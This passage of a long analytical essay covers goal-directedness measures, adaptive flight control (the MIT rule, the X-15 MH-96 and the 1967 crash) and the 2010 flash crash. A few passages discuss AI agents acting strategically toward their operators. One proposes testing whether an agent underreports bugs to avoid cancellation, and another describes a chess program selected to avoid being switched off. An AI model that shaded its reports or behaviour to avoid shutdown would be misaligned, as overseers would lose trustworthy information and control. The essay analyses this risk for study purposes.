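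| Recommender | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, if it learns from users' reactions | High for clicks |
| Pricing program | Yes | While learning | No | Yes | Somewhat | While learning | High for profit, once trained |
| Chess program | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it receives the new rules | High for winning |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Within a task | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Often, if it learns of the change | Uninformative for its own text |

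Kenton and colleagues classified the thermostat, the recommender and programs trained by trial and error, and Dennett classified the thermostat and the chess program. The other classifications come from applying the definitions, and some are debatable.

The accounts differ most on the thermostat. It is purposeful in the 1943 sense because the gap between the actual and target temperatures controls it. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools. The thermostat would still switch the device on in a cold room, so on their account it is not an agent. Its MEG score is the maximum, 0.69 per decision, as long as its choice between on and off is always the uniquely best one for the temperature. The results differ because MEG measures how well a goal fits the system's behavior in the circumstances where it runs, while Kenton and colleagues change those circumstances.

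MEG also gives as much credit for reliably minimizing a quantity as for maximizing it, so the thermostat still scores 0.69 with the cooler attached, even though it does the worst possible thing every time. As a remedy, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. The thermostat's score would then drop from 0.69 to −0.69 when someone swapped the heater for the cooler, although nothing inside the thermostat had changed. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the more useful guide for safety, because problems usually start when circumstances change.

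The selling rule has feedback but no purpose in the 1943 sense, because its sales push the price down further and so add to the disturbance instead of correcting it. Its MEG score can be almost anything, depending on the target chosen. If the target is for prices to keep moving in the direction they last moved, the best choices are to sell after a fall and hold after a rise, so the program gets the maximum score for any single decision, on a goal that nobody gave it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and they note that any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would mean little.

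Whether the recommender's influence on people counts as goal-directed depends on how it is built. Earlier researchers had proposed to make recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, hoping to remove any incentive to change what the user likes. Kenton and colleagues reply that companies commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people started to react differently to what they saw, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to the way it influences people, which their definition counts as goal-directed influence. It would not need a model of the company that runs it to adapt in this way.

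Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject the idea that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weaker than they seem. For example, they object that if there is no cheese in the maze, all behavior is equally good at getting cheese, so every mouse is equally goal-directed toward it. But MEG gives all of these mice a score of zero, which seems right when there is nothing to observe.

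Their objection about detail is harder to meet. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, or whether a tennis player wants to win or to win within an hour. The cliff experiment ran into the same problem when a narrower goal fitted better than the official one. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these methods model a single agent with no others around. If there are two mice in the maze and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the observer needs to know the other mouse's rule, which may depend on the observer's own, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This limitation matters most for strategy toward operators, which always involves at least two parties.

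They conclude that a score measures only the fit between a formal model and a system. That seems right, but it is a less serious problem than they suggest. Dennett had already answered a similar worry by saying that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Once someone has named the variables and the goal, the thermostat's score is as objective as its weight.

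Work on language models has tried to depend less on one setting. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability, since a model may fail a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. The paper measures a model's abilities on subtasks and then checks how far the model uses them in the full task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the environment in controlled ways, adds tasks with several goals, and looks for traces of the goal in the model's internal states. Both methods could show that a language-model agent pursues a task persistently, but they don't directly test whether it predicts its operators' behavior. Testing that would require something like telling the agent that its operators will cancel the project if it reports a bug,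 and seeing whether it reports fewer.

### The chess program and its owner

The chess program's "No" under strategy may look wrong, because chess is the standard example of a strategic game. A program that searches ahead works out the opponent's best reply to each move it considers. It may also have information about a particular opponent. Dennett's prediction of the computer's move depends partly on whether the computer has information that he can't see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

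Suppose one man owns the program, plays against it and repairs it. Dennett observes that a person can take the intentional stance toward it as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. The program responds to him only as its opponent. If he decides to unplug it for good the next time it beats him, it will beat him anyway, because it receives no input about his decision and its search covers only positions on the board. A thousand test games would therefore be as informative about this program as about one with no model of people at all.

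The same was true of a much older machine. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The device was therefore meant to predict the result of decisions made by a pilot who did not want to be hit, but it had no information about the gunners who could turn it off.

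The ability to predict people does not by itself make a system strategic toward its operators. A chess program has no information about its owner's plans and no goal that those plans could affect. A programmer could give it both by changing its inputs and objective, without improving its reasoning. A language-model agent often has both from the start. Its instructions may describe the people who run it, and those people can interrupt its task.

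Commercial pressure could make even a chess program hard to classify. If a company sold many versions of the program and kept the ones that owners left switched on, it might end up with one that sometimes loses. That program would seem to have foreseen its owner's temper, but no part of it predicts anything about him, and its losses would result from the company's selection.

### Where the system ends

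The same thing happens in trading. Take the rule that sells after a fall, and suppose the firm that owns it adjusts the threshold every week. The firm knows the exchange reviews any program that sends more than a certain number of orders a second, so it sets the program to send slightly fewer. If the exchange announced a lower limit, the firm would change the setting before the limit took effect. The program and the firm together pass the test for strategy toward operators, although the program alone fails it.

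The program alone and the program together with its firm also have different operators. The firm operates the program and can retune or stop it, while the exchange and the regulators are the operators of the program and firm together. Whether the trading system is strategic depends on which system is meant and toward whom.

Kenton and colleagues found that whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the process that created it is included. The thermostat alone would not adapt if its heater cooled the room instead, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. The researchers say the same of programs trained by trial and error, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't once it is frozen. They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

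A careless choice of boundary can also lead an analyst to attribute the strategy to the wrong thing. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a model leaves out a real decision but includes the things it directly affects, their method will label those things as decisions. An analyst who studies the program's order rate week by week, but leaves out the firm, could conclude that the program itself was keeping just under the limit. The analyst might then search a few lines of code for a dangerous planner and overlook the people who set the number.

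A sensible way to separate feedback from strategy is by timescale. A firm that retunes its trading program once a week is not part of the feedback loop during a half-hour fall in prices, unless someone there switches the program off. Otherwise the program follows a fixed rule throughout the fall, and the relevant dangers come from feedback. Over a year, the firm's decisions matter more than any version of the code. A regulator might respond to the dangers of feedback with an automatic halt in trading, but the firm can read the rules for the halt and plan around them.

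## Controllers that retune themselves: adaptive control and the X-15

The force from an aircraft's control surfaces grows with air density and the square of the speed, so five degrees of elevator may barely lift the nose at one point in a flight and pitch it up sharply at another. By the 1950s some aircraft covered such a range of speeds and altitudes that no single controller setting suited all of them. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts how this problem drove much of the early work on adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings. This adjustment forms a second feedback loop, which can be unstable even when the ordinary control loop is stable.

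### Steering toward a model

Model-reference adaptive control needs a standard to adapt toward. The engineers write down a reference model, a calculation of how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's command, and run it alongside the real aircraft, which they call the plant. The error e is the plant's output minus the model's. If the controller has one adjustable number, θ, the oldest way to adjust it is the MIT rule of 1958:

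dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

The last factor is the sensitivity, or how much the error changes when θ changes, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the error is positive and raising θ would increase it, the rule lowers θ. This is a form of gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

In *Predictive Control*, an exercise for students at Lund, Greiff derives the rule for a plant whose response has the right shape but an unknown strength k. The controller multiplies the command u by θ, and the sensitivity is proportional to the model's output, m. With the unknown constant absorbed into γ, the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γem, and the controller can measure everything in it.

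Greiff's plant is first-order, which means that it approaches its new output without overshooting. The textbook that he draws on, by Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark, also treats a second-order plant, which can swing:

y″ + a₁y′ + a₂y = kθu

Suppose that the pilot holds the command steady and the model has settled. Differentiating this equation and substituting the rule for dθ/dt gives a characteristic equation of the third degree:

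s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + γkum = 0

This is the cubic that Maxwell analyzed for Jenkin's governor, so his condition applies, and the system is stable only if γkum is less than a₁a₂. The condition is approximate when the command keeps changing.

If all the plant's and model's constants are 1 and γ is 0.1, the model settles at the value of the command. The product γkum is then a tenth of the command squared, and it must stay below 1.

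| Steady command | γkum | Each full swing compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 percent as large |
| 2 | 0.4 | 17 percent |
| 3 | 0.9 | 84 percent |
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 135 percent |

Jenkin's governor became unstable when someone strengthened its brake. Here the plant and the controller are the same in every row, and only the size of the pilot's command changes. The command enters the loop gain twice, because it multiplies both the effect of θ on the aircraft and the effect of the error on θ. A tester who tried commands up to 3 would see the aircraft settle every time. With a fixed linear controller, those tests would be good evidence about a command of 3.5, since such a controller is equally stable for large and small commands until the control surfaces reach their limits. They are not good evidence here, because the pilot's command is part of the loop gain. This strains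 the assumption that the operator is outside the system, as well as the assumption that the system's behavior is fixed.

A simple fix for this fault is to divide the adjustment by 1 + m², which keeps the product below 0.1 for any command. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, list this sort of normalization among the extensions of the basic method. An error about the plant itself is harder to fix. If the plant were first-order, the same calculation would give a quadratic with positive coefficients, which is stable at every command and every rate of adaptation, so an engineer who used that approximation would not know to look for a limit.

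### What the stability proofs left open

The MIT rule's instability led researchers in the 1960s and 1970s to look for rules that came with a proof. They usually found one by constructing a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is never negative and that the system can only reduce. Bernhardsson and Åström give an example with two adjustable parameters:

- plant: dy/dt = −ay + bv
- controller: v = θ₁u − θ₂y
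- model: dm/dt = −cm + du
- adaptation: dθ₁/dt = −γue and dθ₂/dt = γye

Here u is again the command and v is what the controller sends to the plant. The Lyapunov function is

V = ½[e² + (bθ₂ + a − c)²/(bγ) + (bθ₁ − d)²/(bγ)]

V is a weighted sum of the squared error and the squared distances of the two parameters from their ideal values. Differentiating V and using the adaptation rule to cancel terms gives dV/dt = −ce². V therefore never increases, so the parameters stay bounded, and one can then show that the error goes to zero. This holds for any command and any γ, unlike the condition for the MIT rule.

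But the proof does not show that the parameters reach their ideal values. Bernhardsson and Åström use a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = d = 2, for which the ideal values are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. If the command is constant, the plant settles at 0.5θ₁/(1 + 0.5θ₂) times the command. This equals the model's output whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2, so 12 and 10 or 102 and 100 would work as well as 4 and 2, and the data don't show which pair is ideal.

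To find both parameters, the controller needs a command that varies enough, which engineers call persistent excitation. A constant command is exciting of order one and can determine one parameter, while a sine wave is of order two and can determine two. A pilot who holds a steady course gives the controller very little to learn from. The controller could add small test movements of its own, but these would disturb the flight it is supposed to smooth. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit the Soviet engineer Feldbaum with stating this conflict in 1960, under the name dual control.

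Without enough excitation, small disturbances can push the parameters along the line of equally good values. This parameter drift does no visible harm at first, but eventually the parameters may reach values that make the loop unstable, and the output starts to swing violently. Engineers call these episodes bursting. The swings are rich in information, so they may drive the parameters back to sensible values. The output then calms down, and the drift starts again.

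### The counterexamples of 1985

Drift would matter little if the plant were exactly as simple as the proof supposes. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, took algorithms with published stability proofs and simulated them on a plant that was slightly more complicated:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

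The designer knows only the first factor. The second is the kind of fast, well-damped lag that every actuator or flexible structure adds. The first factor alone is stable under any amount of negative feedback, but Maxwell's condition limits the feedback gain for the whole plant to about 17, and the algorithms did not account for that limit.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
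| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output looks settled, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output looks settled for much longer, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the plant's response lags half a cycle behind, so each correction pushes in the wrong direction. A designer can keep such frequencies out of the command. The last two rows are more worrying because the output settled while the feedback gain kept climbing, so an inspector who watched the aircraft but not the gain would have had no warning. The adaptation rule could not stop raising the gain because the disturbance left an error that no setting could remove.

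Making the disturbance smaller only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. If a controller fails after ten minutes, it would take nearly 17 hours to fail with a disturbance a tenth as large, which is longer than most test flights. They concluded that engineers should use the algorithms then available only with a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

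In a commentary printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" but thought the problem was the constant command, which leaves one of the two parameters undetermined. A large enough low-frequency sine wave would determine both and overcome the disturbance. If nobody can choose the command, the controller can monitor it and stop adapting when it contains too little information. Åström compared this to the rule against fitting a model to bad data.

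His account better explains why the parameters drifted. The practical objection remains, because Rohrs and colleagues had already considered excitation and warned that, even with it, a controller may tolerate only an extremely small disturbance.

### Three remedies and what they take for granted

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold, on the assumption that small errors are probably disturbance and that adapting to them does more harm than good. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), a survey of controllers whose adjustable parameters are the weights of a neural network, points out that whoever chooses the threshold needs bounds on the network's error and on the plant's response to control, and that these bounds may not be known. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration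 Suppression* (2026) considers the related idea of ending adaptation altogether.

Leakage, or sigma modification, continually pulls the parameters toward zero. In a simple loop, each update changes the parameter x according to x(next) = b + g·x. Without leakage, the controller keeps all of the old parameter and adds a small push b, so g is 1 and the parameter climbs forever. If the controller discards 0.1 percent of the parameter at each update, g is 0.999, and a constant push of 0.01 takes the parameter to 10 and no further. A push of 0.02 would take it to 20, which is past the limit for the plant in the 1985 paper, so the bound that leakage sets is safe only if the disturbance is small enough.

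In *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a simulated controller without leakage held its output very well, but its four parameters grew without limit under a lasting disturbance. Leakage stops this growth by pulling the parameters toward zero. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that this pull can itself leave an error, whose guaranteed bound depends on the parameter that the designer doesn't know. A variant called e-modification makes the leakage proportional to the error, so that it fades as the error does.

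Projection keeps the parameters within a set boundary. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Annaswamy and Matsutani, 2013) relies on this limit holding whatever the plant does. It assumes that the plant is first-order, apart from the unmodeled dynamics, and that its unknown constant has a known limit. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a proof for plants with more variables, as long as the plant is linear, does not change over time and lets the controller measure its full state. In practice, choosing the boundary may be a matter of judgment. Projection stopped the drift in the experiments behind *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017), but that paper reports no well-defined procedure for choosing the boundary.

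These remedies all rely on knowledge that the controller cannot get by adapting, such as the size of the disturbances or the range in which the right parameters lie. A footbridge designer needs similar knowledge when estimating the largest crowd. An adaptive controller needs less of this knowledge than a fixed one, but someone still has to supply some before the flight.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

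The MH-96 flew long before most of this theory existed. Minneapolis-Honeywell developed it for the Dyna-Soar space plane, and NASA and the Air Force fitted it to the third of their three X-15s. The other two had ordinary stabilizers whose gains the pilot selected.

The MH-96 contained a reference model, but it did not use the MIT rule. Lecture slides from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, class it as a self-oscillating system and contrast it with the model-reference system MIT put on an F-101A fighter. Its designers relied on high gain. If a controller reacts strongly enough to any difference between the aircraft's rotation and the model's, the aircraft will follow the model closely even as the air thins. But the gain at which the loop starts to oscillate changes during flight.

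*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reconstructs how the MH-96 found its gain. A filter picked out the part of the controller's output that oscillated at around half a cycle per second, where instability was expected to show. The system lowered the gain when this oscillation exceeded a fixed threshold and raised it otherwise, so it found where instability began by approaching that point. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) adds that the gain had a fixed maximum, and that the system often drove the control surfaces as fast as they could move.

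Pilots generally rated the third X-15, which had the adaptive controller, as high as the other two or higher, especially during reentry, when conditions changed fastest. But the controller could also surprise them. On its fourth flight, in 1962, Neil Armstrong pushed the stick forward to lower the nose while an automatic mode was holding the wings at a set angle to the airflow. The mode opposed his input, he lost control in roll and yaw for a time, and the aircraft went far off its planned course.

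### Flight 3-65

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, he dropped from a B-52 at 10:30:07 and climbed steeply under rocket power. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in a wingtip pod began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the probe for conditions at altitude, because the program did not require such tests for equipment that was not critical to flight.

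Adams reported that warning lights had come on for the flight-data computer and the instruments. He then switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, for precise tracking. While he rocked the wings for an experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, and the controller on the ground told him he was "looking real good".

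Near the top of the climb, the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work, so the X-15 steered with small rocket jets. Adams took direct control of the jets with a separate stick. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this but evidently forgot. His movements also suggest he was reading the display as if it were still in its normal mode. At 10:33:39 he said that the aircraft felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5.

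After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away. It swung the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

The system was known to oscillate in this way at or near its maximum gain. High gain suits thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. During a dive the air thickens quickly, and the same gain becomes far too high.

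### Did the adaptive controller cause the loss?

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top and went into a spinning dive, while the gain system showed a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller based on a Lyapunov proof, the simulated aircraft recovered. They concluded that all of the program's nearly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

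The simulation shows that a fault of this kind *could* have produced much of what happened, but it is weaker evidence that one did. The 80 percent loss was an assumption, and an ordinary fixed controller stood in for the pilot, so the simulation did not include the possibility of misreading a display. In the simulation, the wing-rocking maneuver was not excessive and the aircraft never came out of its spin. Barshi and colleagues trace the drift in heading to different events, in which unreliable controls and heavy workload kept Adams from noticing or correcting the yaw.

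Their chronology also shows that the spin and the loss of the aircraft need separate explanations, which the phrase "the adaptive controller failed" obscures. The limit cycle started 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin. But Barshi and colleagues conclude that it caused the loads that destroyed the aircraft, after Adams had already recovered from the spin. They think he would probably have prevented the limit cycle by disengaging the MH-96, and would very likely have returned safely if ground controllers had called off the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

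NASA commissioned *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) partly to resolve lingering questions about the adaptive system. Orr and colleagues stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures combined and affected Adams's decisions. The original investigators had given more weight to the pilot's role. They recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and adding a heading indicator to the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

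The NASA account fits the recorded times better and explains more of them. On this account, the accident was mainly a failure of additive safety. A probe that nobody considered important could disturb the controls and the pilot's instruments at once, and the people who might have intervened had poor information. None of this required adaptation, since a fixed controller on the same electrical supply would have been exposed to the same problems. Adaptation mattered at the end, because the MH-96 was designed to work close to instability and continued to do so in conditions that left no margin.

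A better adaptation rule would address only that last part, and perhaps not all of it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), the journal version of the simulation study, describes a controller that allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. On flight 3-65, the surfaces also reached the limit on how fast they could move.

### Bounds and approval

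NASA returned to the idea despite the accident. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, the agency's heavy rocket, uses concepts from the X-15's. Jeb Orr, the technical lead of the 2014 accident review, is also a flight control specialist for the rocket, according to ACGSC's *X 15 lecture agenda*.

Engineers designed the rocket's ordinary controller to fly it without help. The adaptive part can only multiply that controller's gain, by a factor between roughly one-half and two. A large error relative to a reference model raises the multiplier, and oscillation in a band of higher frequencies lowers it, much as in the MH-96. When neither is present, a leak draws the multiplier back to 1, so the adaptive part should do almost nothing on a normal flight. The design combines leakage with a hard boundary like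 that of projection.

This makes approval much easier, because engineers already check that a rocket would remain stable if its gain were half or double the planned value, so the adaptive part stays within a range they would have examined anyway. The check does not quite prove that the adaptive system is stable, since a system can be stable at every fixed gain in a range and still become unstable if the gain changes fast enough within it. Simulation and flight tests have to cover that possibility. In 2013 NASA tried the controller on an F/A-18 fighter programmed to respond like the rocket.

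Civil regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that finish learning before they enter service and excludes those that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration drew the same distinction in its AI roadmap that year.

Most aircraft makers avoid the problem by gain scheduling. Engineers work out suitable settings in advance for each combination of speed and altitude, and the controller looks them up in flight. Such a controller changes its settings constantly, but it is not adaptive by the two-copies test, because two copies with different histories will respond alike at the same speed and altitude. Testers can check the whole table before the first flight. But if a control surface suddenly lost 80 percent of its effect, the controller would keep using the settings for an undamaged aircraft,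 because the speed and altitude would not have changed.

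## The 2010 flash crash: fixed rules in a market that reacts

On May 6, 2010, trading programs in the US stock market kept following their usual rules even though the market no longer responded as usual, much like a gain schedule on a damaged aircraft. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNN Money, 2010). Within 36 minutes of the crash's start, most prices had returned to near their earlier levels.

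### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that pays out according to the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. All E-mini trading is electronic, and offers to buy or sell wait in an order book until someone accepts them. The E-mini had the highest dollar trading volume of any product tied to a US share index, and its price strongly influenced prices in the rest of the stock market.

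The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission jointly wrote the standard account of the afternoon, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, prices were unusually volatile, and buy orders were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010), news organizations identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

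The company used a program that was set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. Within the previous year, the company had sold at least as many contracts in one day by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

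Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis while selling the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. In the 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

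By 2:45:28 the order book held fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders, less than 1 percent of the amount that morning. The program had been selling about 2,600 contracts a minute, so it could have used up the remaining orders in 24 seconds. At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The rule applies when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction.

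The E-mini's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. It had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4 percent in the next 23. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Prices were largely back to normal by 3:08.

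### A volume target as a feedback loop

Marron read the staff report as a story of positive feedback, in which the program's sales raised the volume of trading and the higher volume made it sell faster. A toy loop shows how strong that effect could be. It is an illustration, with no claim to describe the real market. Suppose that B contracts a minute would trade anyway, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

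V(next) = B + 0.09·m·V

This is the same equation as for the microphone and loudspeaker, with a loop gain of 0.09m. The table gives the volume as a multiple of B.

| Minutes after the program starts | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 4.69 | 7.34 |
| 13 | 1.82 | 7.71 | 24.2 |
| Eventually | settles at 1.8 | settles at 10 | grows until the program runs out of contracts |

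The loop runs away when m is above about 11. Whoever set up the program could choose the 9 percent but could not control m, which depends on how soon a contract reaches a buyer who wants to keep it. If long-term buyers withdraw, m and the loop gain both rise, even though the program hasn't changed.

The toy loop also helps with an objection from the exchange. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. The first figure is a fair reminder that many other people were trading. The second is compatible with the program having a large effect on volume. In the toy loop with m at 10, the program raises volume tenfold but never accounts for more than 9 percent of it.

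It is unclear how much of this happened on the day. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The toy loop would need an m of about 9.7 to produce that increase by itself, and the true figure was probably lower, because other investors were selling too and B must have risen. The program also seems to have fallen behind its target. The fast traders' 140,000 contracts were about a third of all volume between 2:41 and 2:44, so roughly 420,000 contracts traded in those minutes. The program's 9 percent target would have been about 38,000 of them, but it sold only about 35,000 in the entire 13 minutes before the pause.

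The program's selling after the pause is harder to reconcile with the feedback explanation. If it had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and finished all 75,000 in about 20 minutes, it sold the other 40,000 in the last six or seven minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising. Heavy selling by the program was therefore not enough to push the price down, and the effect also depended on who was there to buy.

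### Did the fast traders change their behavior?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses much better data than most researchers get, the exchange's records of E-mini trades in the main daytime session from May 3 to May 6. For each trade, the records list the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second, and which side accepted an order that was already waiting. More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days.

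The researchers used each account's trading on the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, the accounts that buy and sell all day without building up a position. An intermediary's net position at the end of the day could average no more than 5 percent of its trading volume, and its minute-by-minute holdings could differ from that position by no more than about 0.5 percent of volume. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. Accounts kept these labels on May 6 whatever they did that day, so a fast trader that suddenly sold off its contracts would have stayed in its group, and its selling would have shown up as a change in the group's behavior.

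For every second of trading, they related the change in a group's holdings to the amount it already held, the previous change, and the price movements in that second and each of the 20 seconds before. The resulting coefficients describe how the group typically traded. On the three ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and to reverse within about ten seconds. The market makers, like traditional dealers, tended to buy as the price fell.

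Kirilenko and colleagues then let every coefficient take a different value during the fall, from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28, and tested the differences. The market makers' coefficients clearly changed, but only one of the fast traders' coefficients differed significantly, and a joint test found no good evidence that the fast traders' pattern had changed.

The fast traders also kept to their usual limit. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and together with the market makers they never held more than 6,000. At its average pace, the program would have filled that capacity in under two and a half minutes. During the fall, investors who were net sellers for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than net buyers bought. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, took most of the difference.

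Fast traders' practice of never holding more than a few thousand contracts is harmless when another buyer will arrive within a second or two. When none does, they pass the same contracts around among themselves. Someone who tested their programs on May 5 could have predicted fairly well how the programs would respond the next day, but would have had no warning of a crash, because the important change was in how everyone else responded to them.

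Arup could measure the push per walker, k, on the Millennium Bridge and rely on it when designing the dampers. Ordinary engineering is less well equipped to deal with m, which depends on whether other people are willing to buy, so nobody could have measured it on May 5 and relied on that value on May 6.

The finding has limits. The fall lasted 808 seconds, which is little data for testing about two dozen coefficients, and failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Averages over 16 accounts could also hide one firm that withdrew and another that traded more. During the recovery, seven of the fast traders' coefficients did change.

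Unchanged behavior can also do more damage in changed conditions. In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When the price was about to drop a step on the ordinary days, these firms made 55 percent of the aggressive sales (those that accept a waiting buy order) among the last 100 contracts at the old price, compared with their usual 34 percent. At the new price, their share was only 15 percent. The pattern on May 6 was similar. In a calm market, this selling speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds and leaves slower traders with a slightly worse deal, but when hardly any buy orders are left, it removes the last of them. The 2017 version presents the statistics on holdings and prices only as correlations, which seems the safer reading.

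CME Group's statement also maintained that its markets had functioned properly all day and its safeguards had worked as designed. Both claims may well be true, and they are consistent with a failure of additive safety. The selling program sold in proportion to volume, the fast traders kept their holdings small, the arbitrageurs kept prices in line, and the order book matched buyers with sellers.

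### Other explanations, and Navinder Sarao

In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit." Later researchers have mostly disagreed about which of several causes deserves the most attention. Kirilenko and colleagues summarize the main alternatives to the staff report's explanation.

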